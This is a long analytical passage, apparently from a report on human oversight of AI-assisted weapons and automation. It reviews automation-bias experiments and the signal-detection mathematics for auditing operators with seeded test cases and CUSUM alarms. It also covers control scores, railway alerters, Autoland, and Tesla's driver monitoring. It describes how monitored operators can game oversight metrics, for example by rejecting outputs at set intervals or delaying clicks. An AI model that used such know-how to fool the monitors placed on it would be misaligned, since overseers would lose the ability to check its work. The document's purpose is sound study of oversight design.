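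Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials where the advice was right, which made this error impossible. A regression limited to wrong advice gives 8.3% and 18.2%, still a clear difference.

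The paper suggests that military training may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. That is plausible, but the cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The regression adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and AI background but not for the year, and it compares cadets from one American academy with civilians from nine countries.

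The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that training against over-reliance does not cure distrust. The 45% figure is doubtful because it is meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the total seems to include trials in which they agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials before removing those in which they agreed, and the paper counts 516. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

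### What reduces the errors

Skitka tested several remedies for automation bias on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer. Some learned in training that they must verify each instruction, and others got an explanation of automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Nothing reduced the number of missed events. Only the explanation reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, from 3.84 of six to 2.59, which is still more than 40%.

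The second crew member's failure suggests that a second reviewer who sits beside the first and sees the first one's answer may add very little. It doesn't show that the EU AI Act's rule is useless, because the Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. Skitka's pairs shared a screen and didn't decide separately, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do.

Holding people accountable did not reliably help either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed airline-style accountability demands on pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the same data, and such pilots may be more careful in general.

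Exposing operators to the aid's failures looks more promising. Manzey and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier work, people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. This is consistent with the Patriot case, in which the Army did not train crews on misclassifications it already knew about. Such exposure is also easy to provide, since a training simulator can produce as many failures as the instructor wants.

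Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI's recommendation made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Displaying the AI's confidence has a better record. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability in each case, but this did not improve their decisions, since a person can correct a model only by using information the model lacks.

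Kahn and colleagues tested a cruder signal, a statement that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the tested adviser, 8.5% against 4.6%, while the matched civilians hardly reacted. (Overall switching rates differ between the paper's text and its summary table, so these sizes are uncertain.) Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration. Trusting a tested system more would be sensible in the field, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing, and a contractor's exaggerated claim would presumably have influenced them just as much.

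Making people think before they see the machine's answer may work best against over-reliance. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos showed in 2021 that such designs, which include asking for the person's own decision first, reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least. People in the aircraft surveys also gave an answer before they saw advice, which may partly explain why they followed so little of the wrong advice when people in Skitka's cockpit study followed so much. These designs take time, which an air-defence crew under missile attack may not have.

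### From students to trained crews

Professionals make the same errors, so careless students can't explain these results. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Pilots in an icing simulation did worse with inaccurate advice than with no aid, although they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice was wrong. In another study, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had failed to announce.

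The effect may be larger or smaller in the field than in these experiments. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, within little more than an hour of flying, while a fielded system might run for months without an obvious failure. That should make real crews less watchful than the students. But crews know their equipment far better than the participants did, and they have much more at stake than the West Point cadets, who earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for finishing the survey. Kahn also points out that armed forces control how their people train and work to a degree few employers can. Real danger may sharpen attention, but it can also distort judgement, as the Navy's medical staff thought it had on the Vincennes.

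It seems safe to expect that some trained operators will follow wrong advice they could have checked, but Skitka's 65% is not a suitable figure for a weapon's risk estimate.

### Signs that a system could record

Manzey and colleagues came closest to recording operators' checks directly. They had 56 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Most readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the log recorded which ones each student opened. Forty-two of the students had an aid that diagnosed faults. In the main experiment, it was right 18 times and then wrong once. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

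Eleven of those eighteen had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Checking a log of opened files would catch a reviewer who never played the intercepted calls behind a target, but it would not have caught these eleven. Some of them had probably looked at the readings without taking them in. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis to ask what each person had seen. They concluded that some people don't check, some notice the contradiction but discount it, and some look at the reading without registering it.

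Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. When the aid was right, the two groups spent the same time on each reading. Reading time therefore separated the groups only in the one case where the aid was wrong, and a system that can't identify its own wrong outputs can't determine when to check for that difference.

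Overall response time is harder to interpret. People usually respond more slowly to rare signals as a watch goes on, while someone who has stopped checking recommendations can approve them faster. A monitor that flags only slow responses would therefore miss an operator who approves everything immediately. In Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 experiment, the groups differed widely in how many failures they caught but not in how fast they responded.

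The breadth of a person's search can also be a misleading measure of attention. Over time, the students in the spacecraft experiment opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening about 93% of the necessary ones. A system that counted clicks would have recorded a decline, although the students had mostly become more efficient. To tell the difference, designers would have to work out which evidence a reviewer needs for each type of decision, as Moray and Inagaki recommended.

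A good operator should usually agree with a good machine, so high agreement doesn't by itself show that oversight has degraded. Even a perfect operator would follow most instructions from an aid as reliable as Skitka's. Asking operators doesn't settle whether oversight has degraded either, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that supported their decision but had never appeared.

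Operators also differ a great deal. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, about half of the participants made no omission errors, while others missed most of the six events. Participants also varied in how many wrong instructions they followed, from none to all six. A threshold that suits the average operator will therefore fit many individuals badly. In the spacecraft experiment, an alarm for incomplete checking would have caught seven of the eighteen people who followed the wrong diagnosis. It would probably also have gone off for some who rejected the diagnosis, because both groups opened a similar share of the necessary readings.

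## Theory: what a system can infer from an operator's decisions

A system that detects degraded oversight has to tell good operator performance from bad on uncertain evidence, much as operators have to tell good machine outputs from bad. Signal detection theory describes both tasks. It treats the ability to distinguish two kinds of case and the readiness to flag a case as separate quantities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

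### Sensitivity and criterion

In this theory, each output seems more or less convincing to the operator. Correct outputs seem more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, because a school bus in smoke can look like a truck. The operator approves everything above some cut-off, called the criterion. *H* is the share of correct outputs that the operator approves (hits), and *F* is the share of wrong outputs that the operator approves (false approvals).

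Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example that fits this case. Wrong outputs average 0 on the scale and correct ones average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An operator who approves everything above 0.5 approves 93% of correct outputs (*H*) and 31% of wrong ones (*F*). If the operator becomes stricter and moves the cut-off to 1.5, without getting any better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, *H* falls to 69% and *F* to 7%.

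Two formulas recover these quantities from the rates:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.98) is about 2.05. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. It is 2 for both versions of the operator above, and it would be 0 for someone who can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The criterion, *c*, is negative for an operator who leans towards approval and positive for one who leans towards refusal. Some authors count the rejection of a wrong output as the hit, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does, which leaves *d′* unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*.

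Vigilance researchers disagree about whether operators' sensitivity (*d′*) or their criterion changes during a watch. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when factory inspectors find fewer faulty items late in a shift, the usual reason is that their criterion has moved. A low *d′* is not necessarily the operator's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) first asks whether the signs of a problem are accessible to the overseer, then whether the overseer can detect them. The people who reviewed the Minab target list from outdated data would have had a *d′* near zero for errors that the data did not reveal, however hard they looked.

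*d′* is independent of the criterion only if both kinds of output produce bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no answers. Having operators rate their confidence from 1 to 6 on the console could supply the data for a test, but it would add a few seconds to each case.

### Two operators with the same log

Suppose a machine is right in 90% of cases. Operator A approves 98% of its correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. Operator B pays no attention and approves 91.2% of everything at random. In 1,000 reviews they produce these results:

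| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved (of 900) | 882 | 821 |
| Wrong outputs approved (of 100) | 30 | 91 |
| All approvals | 912 | 912 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.6 | 0 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.8 | −1.4 |

B lets through three times as many wrong outputs as A, but their approval rates are the same. A longer log of approvals doesn't help tell them apart, because each approval is exactly as likely to come from A as from B.

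Several proposals for auditing human review use rates of this kind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares how often the operator overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate, on the sound principle that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing it. B would pass this test easily, because B overrides 8.8% of outputs from a machine that is wrong 10% of the time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends that auditors also review individual cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise supplements its rates by checking the quality of a sample of reviews. B would fail an audit of that kind, because the auditor would look at what B had approved.

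A case with a known answer helps distinguish A from B. If the operator approves an output that the organisation knows to be wrong, the evidence favours B by about three to one (0.912 against 0.30). If the operator rejects it, the evidence favours A by about eight to one (0.70 against 0.088).

### How many known cases it takes

Suppose the organisation slips five known wrong cases into the queue as a seeded test and raises an alarm if the operator rejects fewer than two. A sets off this alarm by bad luck with a probability of

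0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 3%

B escapes it by luck about 6.5% of the time. That is a good result for five cases, but B is an extreme operator, and a commander probably worries more about operators who are slowly getting worse.

Suppose A's rejection rate for wrong outputs slides from 70% to 50%. The organisation accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the slide. The usual approximation for the number of known wrong cases is

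*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 35

If one review in 100 is a known wrong case, an operator must complete 3,500 reviews to see 35 of them. That takes about 19 hours of continuous work at 20 seconds per review, the pace one Israeli officer reported for Lavender. In that time, an operator who had already gone from catching 70% of wrong outputs to catching 50% would approve about 175 of the machine's wrong outputs, about 70 more than before the drop. Detecting a smaller drop, from 70% to 60%, takes about 136 known cases and 76 hours.

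Estimates of *d′* from so few cases are also unstable. If an operator rejects all five known wrong cases, *F* is zero and the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it to measure how well people recognise AI teammates. If an operator approved 98 of 100 known correct outputs, the corrected *d′* is 3.35 with five rejections out of five wrong cases and 2.64 with four, so one moment of inattention or one unusually hard case would look like a serious decline.

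### What else moves the numbers

All these calculations assume that the machine's accuracy is constant, but it changes with the weather, the enemy's camouflage and each software update. Suppose A slips to rejecting only half of the wrong outputs while the machine's accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The approval rate barely changes, from 91.2% to 91.3%, but wrong approvals rise from 30 to 70 per 1,000 reviews. Known wrong cases avoid this problem because they measure the rejection rate directly, but only as long as they resemble the mistakes the machine currently makes. Cases collected before an update may test for errors that no longer occur.

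Organisations could instead wait to learn which outputs were wrong. This suits fraud because customers complain about payments they never made. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) recommends that where the correct answer eventually becomes known, an organisation should measure both the person and the machine against it and use the better predictor. Even then, the delay is a problem, because an analyst who takes 20 seconds per case and works eight hours a day will have decided about 43,000 cases before the first complaints arrive a month later. For many other decisions, including strikes on people whom nobody identifies afterwards, the organisation may never learn the correct answer.

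Outcomes also tend to become known for only one kind of decision. A bank learns about the fraud it let through but rarely finds out whether a payment it blocked was honest, and armed forces seldom learn what a rejected target was. If investigators follow up only the approved cases, they find that 3.3% of A's approvals were wrong. They would find the same error rate if A approved cases at random and the machine was right 96.7% of the time. To tell whether the low error rate comes from the reviewer or the machine, somebody has to investigate a sample of the rejections.

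Operators also respond to measurement. If they know that their override rate and response time are tracked, they can reject every eleventh output without looking at it and wait before they click. Sensitivity also depends on workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes a reviewer who keeps pressing the approve button by the three-hundredth harmless request, while another who gets only five requests reads each one. A *d′* measured on a quiet night is therefore weak evidence of how well an operator would perform during an attack with hundreds of alerts, and asking the operator about more cases can make the overall operation less safe.

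### Detecting a change as it happens

A system doesn't have to wait for a full batch of 35 cases. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page described a running score, now known as CUSUM, for noticing when a process has changed. For the slide from 70% to 50%, a simple version works like this:

1. Start at zero. Add 3 points each time the operator approves a known wrong case.
2. Subtract 2 points each time the operator rejects one, but never go below zero.
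3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 22.

An operator who still rejects 70% of wrong outputs triggers this alarm by chance about once every 650 known cases. If the operator slips to 50%, the alarm comes after 35 cases on average, which is little better than the fixed test. The method does much better when oversight collapses. An operator who starts approving at random, as B does, triggers the alarm after about nine known cases, or five hours of work at the same pace.

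Every decision has a response time, which the system can use as evidence of inattention without knowing the right answer. Suppose an attentive operator answers within three seconds in 5% of cases and an inattentive one in 50%. A single quick answer is then ten times as likely from an inattentive operator. Five in a row would be 100,000 times as likely if the answers were independent, but quick answers come in bursts. A drone that films the same tank column for a minute, for example, sends its operator a run of easy cases. The calculation also depends on how fast this operator answers when inattentive, which the organisation can learn only by observing periods when it has other evidence that attention had failed. Response times are most useful for deciding when to insert the next test case with a known answer.

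### Why the system can't use its own judgement as the standard

A system that grades operators by how often they agree with it will count every rejection as a mistake and give a perfect grade to an operator who approves everything, because it puts forward only outputs it has assessed as correct. A designer might still choose this measure, since the system's assessment is available immediately for every output, while known cases are slow and expensive. In the example, A and B each make 88 "mistakes" per 1,000 reviews, and A's include the 70 times A stopped a wrong output.

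A subtler design uses the machine's confidence scores. If the scores are accurate, about 30% of the outputs rated at 70% are wrong, so a good operator should reject more of those than of outputs rated at 99%. The system can check for this pattern without knowing which outputs are wrong. But an operator who looks only at the score and rejects every output with a low one will also show this pattern. If 50 of the machine's 100 wrong outputs have low scores and the rest have high ones, this operator will catch the first 50 and miss the others, and a stricter threshold in the software could do the same job.

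This limit applies to any system that shares the error under review. Such a system can check how operators handle cases it rates as uncertain, but operators are there mainly to catch the mistakes it makes with confidence, and in those cases the standard it uses to judge them is wrong.

### A second model or an independent sensor

The standard could come from a second model, but designers would still need cases with known answers to find out how often both models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the second model will share only about 10 of the first model's mistakes and can flag the other 90. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both models learned from similar images, it will share 55 and can flag only 45. It will also object to 45 correct outputs.

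In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a second model caught errors only when it could check the source documents. An AI reviewer checked financial summaries that another AI had drafted, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The experimenters limited how many times the reviewer could look up the original company filings, which dated from after the models' training. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, so even the perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. The reviewer could also find the correct figure in a document, whereas a system identifying a vehicle through smoke rarely has such a record to check.

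The reply is therefore stronger when it relies on independent evidence. At Minab, a second program reading the same database would also have classified the school as a military building, but a recent satellite image might have revealed the mistake. A weapon with a camera and a radar that fail under different conditions can catch many errors that neither sensor could catch alone.

But engineers who have a good second sensor will normally connect it to the machine to make its outputs more accurate. The errors that then reach the operator are those that both sensors missed, and the system again has no standard to check them against. Having fewer errors improves safety, but it also means that natural mistakes provide less evidence about the operator. Engineers could keep the second sensor separate from the machine in some cases and use it only to grade the operator, but few commanders would accept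 a less accurate weapon for that purpose.

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers from their pattern of agreement, without knowing any of the right answers. Applied to a machine, a second model and an operator, the method could in principle estimate how often each is wrong. The standard version assumes that, within any given kind of case, the observers make their mistakes independently. If the machine and the second model share an error, the method treats their answer as correct and counts the operator's objection as an error.

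Operators who see the machine's answer first aren't independent observers either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, because they anchored on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as in the designs that Buçinca and colleagues found to reduce over-reliance. This would make comparing the two judgements much fairer, although both may still be based on the same blurred image.

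### Measuring human responsibility

Some researchers have tried to put a number on the human contribution itself. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of the outcome remains uncertain to someone who knows what the machine concluded. If *Y* is the machine's label, target or non-target, and *Z* is the final action, then

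responsibility = entropy(*Z* given *Y*) / entropy(*Z*)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and an operator's score is the entropy of their decisions once the label is known. An operator who always follows the label scores 0, because the label determines the decision. One who departs from it at random in one case in ten scores 0.47, and one who ignores it and tosses a coin scores 1.

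Giving a coin-tosser the highest possible score makes sense if the aim is to measure causal influence, since the coin-tosser does determine who gets attacked. But a score that rates behaviour like B's so highly is unsuitable for detecting bad oversight.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an autonomous weapon whose operator can overrule it either way. They assumed that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is, and that neither party's abilities change over time. When the machine's *d′* is more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, which means that such an operator usually does best to follow the machine. The operator's share of responsibility rises if the operator and the machine weigh errors very differently, for example if the operator is far more reluctant to hit a civilian. Douer and Meyer also assumed that the two base their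 judgements on uncorrelated observations, so the model leaves out the shared-error problem.

The model also implies that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same responsibility. This holds only because the model ignores time and assumes the operator decides every case, so it leaves out the difference between the two when an operator does not respond.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions on 60 students who sorted rectangles into long and short ones, as if they were inspecting factory goods. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. The experimenters set each student's sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of the two kinds overlapped. Every student worked with two machines, one preset to low sensitivity and the other to high sensitivity.

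| Student's *d′* | Machine's *d′* | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except where weak students worked with a good machine. These students overrated their ability and took almost four times as much responsibility as they should have. Together with the machine they reached a *d′* of 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have reached by following the light. A regulator who used the score as a target for meaningful human involvement would have preferred them to students who trusted the machine and made fewer mistakes.

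### Scoring human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a Control Quality Score for military AI agents, which the system would compute continuously during a mission. It combines six measures, each between 0 and 1:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of its orders matches what the operator meant
- how much its behaviour changes when the operator corrects it
- how close its beliefs are to the operator's
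- how much remains of a fixed budget for irreversible actions
- how recently the operator confirmed a summary of the agent's state
- what share of a swarm responds and behaves consistently

The overall score is the lowest of the six scores, so a high score on one can't offset a low score on another. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it enters a safe state, such as holding position or returning to base. A missed confirmation also limits the agent to reversible actions, which is a sensible response to a lost link or an absent operator.

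The score is much less useful for a badly calibrated operator. It treats the gap between the agent's beliefs and the operator's as the sign of trouble, and it normally requires the agent to defer when the operator overrules it. An operator who agrees with everything closes that gap. In Sahoo's invented scenario, an enemy feeds false sensor data to three of eight surveillance drones, and the score drops because the commander hasn't accepted the drones' conclusion. If the commander had believed the false data too, the belief measure would have stayed high.

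Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real data. The scenario's arithmetic also needs correcting. The budget measure falls to 0.71 and, by its formula, can't rise again unless the commander enlarges the budget, yet the overall score, which is supposed to be the lowest of the six measures, later recovers to 0.86.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores the state deploying a weapon, where other methods might score a mission in progress. The score is a weighted average of five ratings: how well the state understands the weapon, how well it can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. High ratings can therefore offset a low one. A state with full marks on four ratings and 0.60 for override scores 0.88, just above the 0.875 required when a target is 85% likely to be civilian.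 Sahoo's rule of taking the lowest value would give it 0.60.

The weights are illustrative. Eleven real cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and only a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system passed, scoring 0.91. When Nayak and colleagues had three instances of a language model score the same cases independently, all three gave that system between 0.80 and 0.82, which is below the passing score.

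In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and expensive tests of people at their actual tasks. The score for cyber weapons is much closer to a checklist. A state scores higher if it has an override that works at any moment, and it would get the same score whether operator A or operator B held the switch.

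## Measuring the operator: trials of eye, brain and behaviour monitoring

A system can measure the operator directly instead of inferring their state from a log of approvals. Railways have done this for more than a century. On early electric trains, the driver had to hold down a spring-loaded handle or pedal. This acted as a heartbeat signal from the person instead of the console, and the train braked if he let go.

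### Detecting that someone is there

A person's weight can hold down a pedal after they lose consciousness. On 31 January 2003 a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney. His train entered a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h and derailed, killing him and six passengers. A commission of inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal down.

Vigilance devices, which American railways call alerters, give a warning if the driver hasn't touched any control for a set period, and brake the train if he doesn't respond. At normal running speeds, US federal rules set this period, in seconds, at roughly 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour. A train at 60 mph gets 40 seconds and one at 80 mph gets 30, so both travel two-thirds of a mile before the warning. A weapon designer could likewise set the interval by how much harm the weapon can do unsupervised.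 For example, a gun that can engage a new target every ten seconds could fire at four targets in 40 seconds.

Railway safety specialists have long worried that a drowsy driver can press the alerter button almost by reflex. A driver who is wide awake may also be unable to supervise. In June 2012 two freight trains collided head-on near Goodwell, Oklahoma, killing three crew members. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash partly on an engineer who could not see and correctly interpret the signals. An alerter can't detect this problem because it resets whenever the driver moves the throttle.

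### Autoland's first real emergency

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland that lands a plane when the pilot can't. The Air Current traces the idea to a 1999 Learjet crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others after a loss of cabin pressure incapacitated the pilots. Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button. It can also start by itself, for example when it detects a lack of pilot interaction, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. Once started, it selects an airport, flies there, communicates with air traffic control and lands.

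Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) that the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The plane's emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell below a safe level. Neither pilot was incapacitated. They could have cancelled Autoland but chose to leave it on, and it landed the plane near Denver.

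On the way, the plane broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. AVweb's early report, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, also gave this as the cause. But Autoland had apparently started because of low cabin pressure and a sustained emergency descent, and neither establishes that a pilot is unconscious. The account of what happened in the cockpit comes from the company. When The Air Current published its article, the pilots had not spoken publicly and the Federal Aviation Administration was still investigating.

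*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation by mid-October 2026. The landing was successful, but it is poor evidence that Autoland can recognise an incapacitated pilot, because the emergency was not pilot incapacitation, as the system had diagnosed.

The wrong diagnosis matters because Garmin and the regulators had assumed that nobody would be able to fly the plane. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight whose crew is incapacitated has little chance of ending well. Regulators therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than they demand of automatic landing systems on airliners. If, for illustration, an automatic landing failed once in 1,000 attempts, it would make an unconscious crew much safer, but it would multiply the risk by a hundred for a healthy crew that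 would fail only once in 100,000 landings. The King Air's pilots, who had just lost cabin pressure, were somewhere between these extremes.

Autoland also hindered them. One of them said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The system also cannot abandon a landing and try again. Garmin had designed the controls partly to stop frantic passengers from interfering. A fallback built for an absent operator can therefore hinder one who is in fact present, and a weapon's designers would have to plan for both cases.

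### Avoiding the ground without judging the pilot

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16, in service since 2014, works without estimating the pilot's condition. The software continually calculates the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When any further delay would mean hitting the ground, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved at least ten pilots, including a student who blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. It would have responded the same way if the student had been awake but staring at a target.

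This works because flying into the ground is always a mistake, and because the system acts so late that a competent pilot would already have pulled up. Few rules for using weapons are this clear. The closest equivalent is probably a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, that the weapon's software refuses to target regardless of who approves the strike. Such a block would work even with nobody at the console, but it depends on an accurate map. Terrain rarely changes, but buildings can change use, and the targeting database still listed the school at Minab as a military building years after it became a school.

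### Hands and eyes in cars

By far the largest test of attention monitoring is in cars. With Level 2 driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over. The driver is therefore on the loop, in much the same position as the supervisor of an automatic weapon.

Many cars check for attention with a sensor that measures torque, the small twisting force that hands apply to the steering wheel. If the sensor registers nothing for a while, the car warns the driver. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a careful driver with a light grip may set off warnings, while a driver who grips the wheel and reads a phone may not.

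A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention. It usually uses infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the face, estimates where the head and eyes are pointing, and times how long the driver looks away from the road. To detect drowsiness, it can use PERCLOS, the share of a given period in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. Researchers in the 1990s compared PERCLOS with sleep-deprived volunteers' lapses in a reaction-time test, which gave them an independent standard for drowsiness. Few of the more ambitious measures have such a standard.

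Monitoring can change what drivers do. In 2017, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported on a camera system in commercial trucks. Compared with silent monitoring, warnings in the cab reduced fatigue events by about two-thirds, and by about 95% when the driver's company also received reports. The study counted signs of fatigue on camera, not crashes, and one of the researchers worked for the system's maker. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that an alarm works better when a supervisor follows it up.

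Drivers also learn what satisfies the monitor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for about a month. Over some 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but hadn't turned it enough for the sensor to register. With practice, drivers let fewer warnings escalate, but many used the time between warnings to do other things. A drop in escalated warnings could therefore mean that drivers are paying more attention, or only that they have learned when to respond.

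In March 2024 the IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems on their safeguards against inattention and misuse. It rated one system, on a Lexus, acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. These ratings cover design features, such as whether the car detects that the driver is looking away and how quickly it steps up its warnings, so a good rating doesn't show that a car crashes less often. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that a vice president of the institute sees more distraction with partial automation and no safety benefit.

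UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires some of these safeguards in countries that apply it. The car must monitor whether the driver is disengaged, escalate its warnings and, if the driver still does not respond, bring itself to a stop. These rules on absent and inattentive operators are much clearer than anything in the American weapons directive or the Geneva text. But the monitor can still miss a driver who looks at the road without understanding what is happening there.

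### The Tesla recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger controls to Autopilot through a software update. Tesla conceded in its filing that the existing controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

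NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
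| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 70 mph, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds, so most of these drivers should have had time to brake. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing the road, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen it in time.

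These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. The investigation is strong evidence that a monitor can count drivers as engaged when they aren't watching the road, but it doesn't establish how often this happens, because NHTSA studied crashes and not uneventful trips. Gaps in Tesla's data also left the true crash rate uncertain. NHTSA thought the risk came from a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and the confidence it encouraged by being easy to engage and doing much of the driving.

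Tesla's remedy included larger alerts, closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. By the end of 2025 the company had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers pay more attention.

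NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in April 2024. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The following month, the agency sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), listing 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. It had also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update.

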